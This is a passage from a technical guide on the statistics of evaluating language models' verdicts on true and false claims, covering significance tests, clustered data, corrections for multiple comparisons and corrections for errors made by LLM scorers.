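A model's verdicts can change between runs even when no method is applied. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models flawed engineering problems and valid twins of them, then repeated part of the test. On one family of 18 flawed problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 of them. Three verdicts changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Such changes don't favour either side in McNemar's test, but they make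 a real effect harder to detect because they raise the share of verdicts that change.

### Testing whether the effect differs between classes

A significant McNemar's test result for one class but not the other does not show that a method works on only one class. Suppose a method corrects 12 wrong verdicts and makes 3 right ones wrong on 100 false claims, and corrects 10 and makes 3 wrong on 100 true claims. The p-values are 0.04 and 0.09, so only the effect on false claims is significant at the 0.05 level, but the gains in accuracy are similar, at nine points for false claims and seven for true ones.

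The right test compares the two changes directly. In the main example, accuracy rises by 20 points on false claims and falls by 12 on true ones, a difference of 32 points. The two changes have standard errors of 4.5 and 4.3 points, which combine in the same way as for the class gap to give a standard error of 6.2 points for the difference. The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from 20 to 44 points.

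Fisher's exact test serves the same purpose when counts are small. It tests whether repairs make up the same share of changed verdicts in both classes. Here, repairs are 4 of 20 changed verdicts for true claims and 22 of 24 for false ones, which gives a p-value of about 0.0000015.

With several models, wordings or runs, a mixed logistic model is more convenient. It predicts whether each verdict is right from the method, the class and their interaction, and includes a separate difficulty level for each claim. The interaction is the difference in the method's effect between the classes. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses models of this form to test whether the effect of web search depends on how people access a chatbot. The interaction is measured in log-odds, so when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, the result can differ from a comparison in percentage points.

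A stricter criterion alone could produce this difference, so the tester should also check the change in balanced accuracy. It is +4 points here, with an interval from −2 to +10, so it is unclear whether balanced accuracy rose.

### Claims that are not independent

The formulas so far assume that verdicts are independent, but verdicts on ten paraphrases of one claim are correlated. A model will probably get most of them right if it has learned the fact and most of them wrong if it hasn't.

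For groups of m equally correlated answers, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where ρ is the correlation within a group. With 100 true claims, ten paraphrases of each, 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points instead of the correct 3.4. In real tests, Miller found that the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the one that assumed independence on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages.

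The usual remedy is a bootstrap over claims:

1. Draw claims at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Keep everything that belongs to a claim together: its paraphrases, repeated answers, true and false versions, and verdicts with and without the method.
3. Recalculate A_T, A_F, the class gap and the effect of the method.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

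*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason, and the software library *evalci* (2026) has a function that does this. For the same reason, Huang's intervals depend mainly on the number of dilemmas.

Pairing true and false versions of the same claim can make an interval narrower or wider. If the model tends to get both versions right or both wrong, as it would if its answers depended on whether it knew the fact, the errors in A_T and A_F are positively correlated. They partly cancel in the class gap and add up in balanced accuracy. With 100 pairs, 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.4, the standard error of the gap falls from 6.5 to 5.0 points and that of balanced accuracy rises from 3.2 to 3.8. If the model instead tends to accept both versions or reject both, it gets one right and one wrong, so the correlation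 is negative and both effects reverse. Resampling pairs accounts for the correlation in either case.

Claims on the same topic can be related too. When they are, the tester should resample topics, but there may be only ten. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary intervals, Miller's corrected intervals and bootstrap intervals were all unreliable with little clustered data. Only intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters contained the right value as often as they should. It's easier to avoid the problem by collecting a few claims on each of many topics.

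### Many models and many prompts

At a 5% significance level, about one test in 20 will find a difference when there is none. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Comparing every pair takes six tests, and at least one was significant in 19% of simulations. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) reduced this to 4%. With six real models and 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

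Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, for k tests, compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Testing five prompts on two classes already makes ten comparisons. Suppose the p-values of 0.00004 and 0.012 were the two smallest of those ten. After correction, the first would pass its threshold of 0.005, but the second would miss its threshold of 0.0056. The write-up would then report a significant benefit on false claims and no significant harm on true ones, even though accuracy on true claims fell by 12 points, with an uncorrected interval from −20 to −4. Correcting for multiple tests reduces false positives but makes real harm easier to miss, so the write-up should include the interval for each class whether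 or not its p-value passes.

The alternative is to base conclusions on fewer tests. *FutureBench* (2026), which measures how often models adopt false answers from a text, names one comparison as its primary test and labels all the others exploratory. This works only if the tester chooses the primary test before seeing the results. With either approach, the number of tests reported should include every prompt, model and summary score tried, not just those in the final table.

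### When another model marks the answers

If the model under test answers in free text, testers often have a second model mark each answer as correct or incorrect. This scorer makes mistakes too. Let θ be the real accuracy, q1 the share of correct answers that the scorer marks correct, and q0 the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. The share it marks correct, p, includes the correct answers it recognises and the incorrect ones it lets through:

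p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction, which comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on medical screening. In its running example, q0 is 0.7 and q1 is 0.9. The two errors then cancel only when a model's real accuracy is 75%. A model with a real accuracy of 50% gets a reported accuracy of 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%, and a model with a real accuracy of 90% gets 84%.

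The scorer also shrinks differences, multiplying them by q0 + q1 − 1, which is 0.6 here. A real improvement from 50% to 70% appears as an improvement from 60% to 72%.

#### What the correction costs

The tester has to estimate q0 and q1 by marking some answers by hand, and the errors in those estimates carry over into θ. With n answers marked by the scorer, and m0 incorrect and m1 correct answers also marked by hand, the standard error of θ is approximately

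√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Suppose the scorer marks 60% of 1,000 answers as correct, and the tester checks 100 answers of each kind by hand. The standard error would be 1.5 points if the scorer's errors were ignored, but the corrected accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5.2 points. That would fall only to 4.6 points if the scorer marked an unlimited number of answers.

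Marking 200 random answers by hand, without the scorer, would leave an uncertainty of 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues find that if a scorer is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be worthwhile, and more often when the model's true accuracy is far from 50%. None of the seven scorers they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

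#### When the scorer treats methods or classes differently

The correction still works if the tested model is more or less accurate than the model whose answers the tester marked by hand. But it assumes that q0 and q1 stay the same, and a new method can change them.

Suppose a baseline and a debate both have a real accuracy of 70%. The scorer has the error rates above on the baseline's answers, but the debate's answers are longer and more convincing, so the scorer accepts 45% of the incorrect ones instead of 30%. The reported accuracies are 72% for the baseline and 76.5% for the debate. Correcting both with the baseline's error rates gives 70% and 77.5%, which increases the false gain from 4.5 points to 7.5.

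A scorer that misreads one verdict more often than the other can create a false accuracy gap between the classes. For example, a scorer might read 30% of "false" verdicts as "true" and 10% of "true" verdicts as "false". On true claims, the correct verdict is "true", so q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.7. On false claims, q1 is 0.7 and q0 is 0.9. If A_T and A_F are both really 70%, the scorer reports 72% and 52%, a gap of 20 points. Correcting both with the average rates (0.8 for both q1 and q0) widens the gap to 33 points, with an A_T of 87% and an A_F of 53%. Correcting each class with its own rates restores 70% for both.

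A scorer can make one kind of error far more often than the other. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked science answers against lists of required points. It marked 10.4% of the absent points as present, but only 0.1% of the present points as absent. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, so a hand-marked sample that missed those lines would understate its error rate.

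Adding claims doesn't correct for a scorer that favours one method. Anand separated the sources of variation in 350,000 scores that nine models gave to other models' answers. One source was disagreement between scorers about which systems deserved higher marks, and only adding scorers reduces that part of the variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring the choice of scorer and prompt made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. In simulations, confidence intervals calculated this way contained the right value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate.

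The easiest way to avoid scorer errors is to have the tested model end its answer with a fixed word for "true" or "false", which ordinary software can read. Where that isn't possible, the tester needs eight error rates: the scorer's two error rates for each class, under both the baseline and the method. At 50 hand-marked answers per rate, the tester would have to mark 400 answers, which is every answer in a test of 200 claims run with and without the method.
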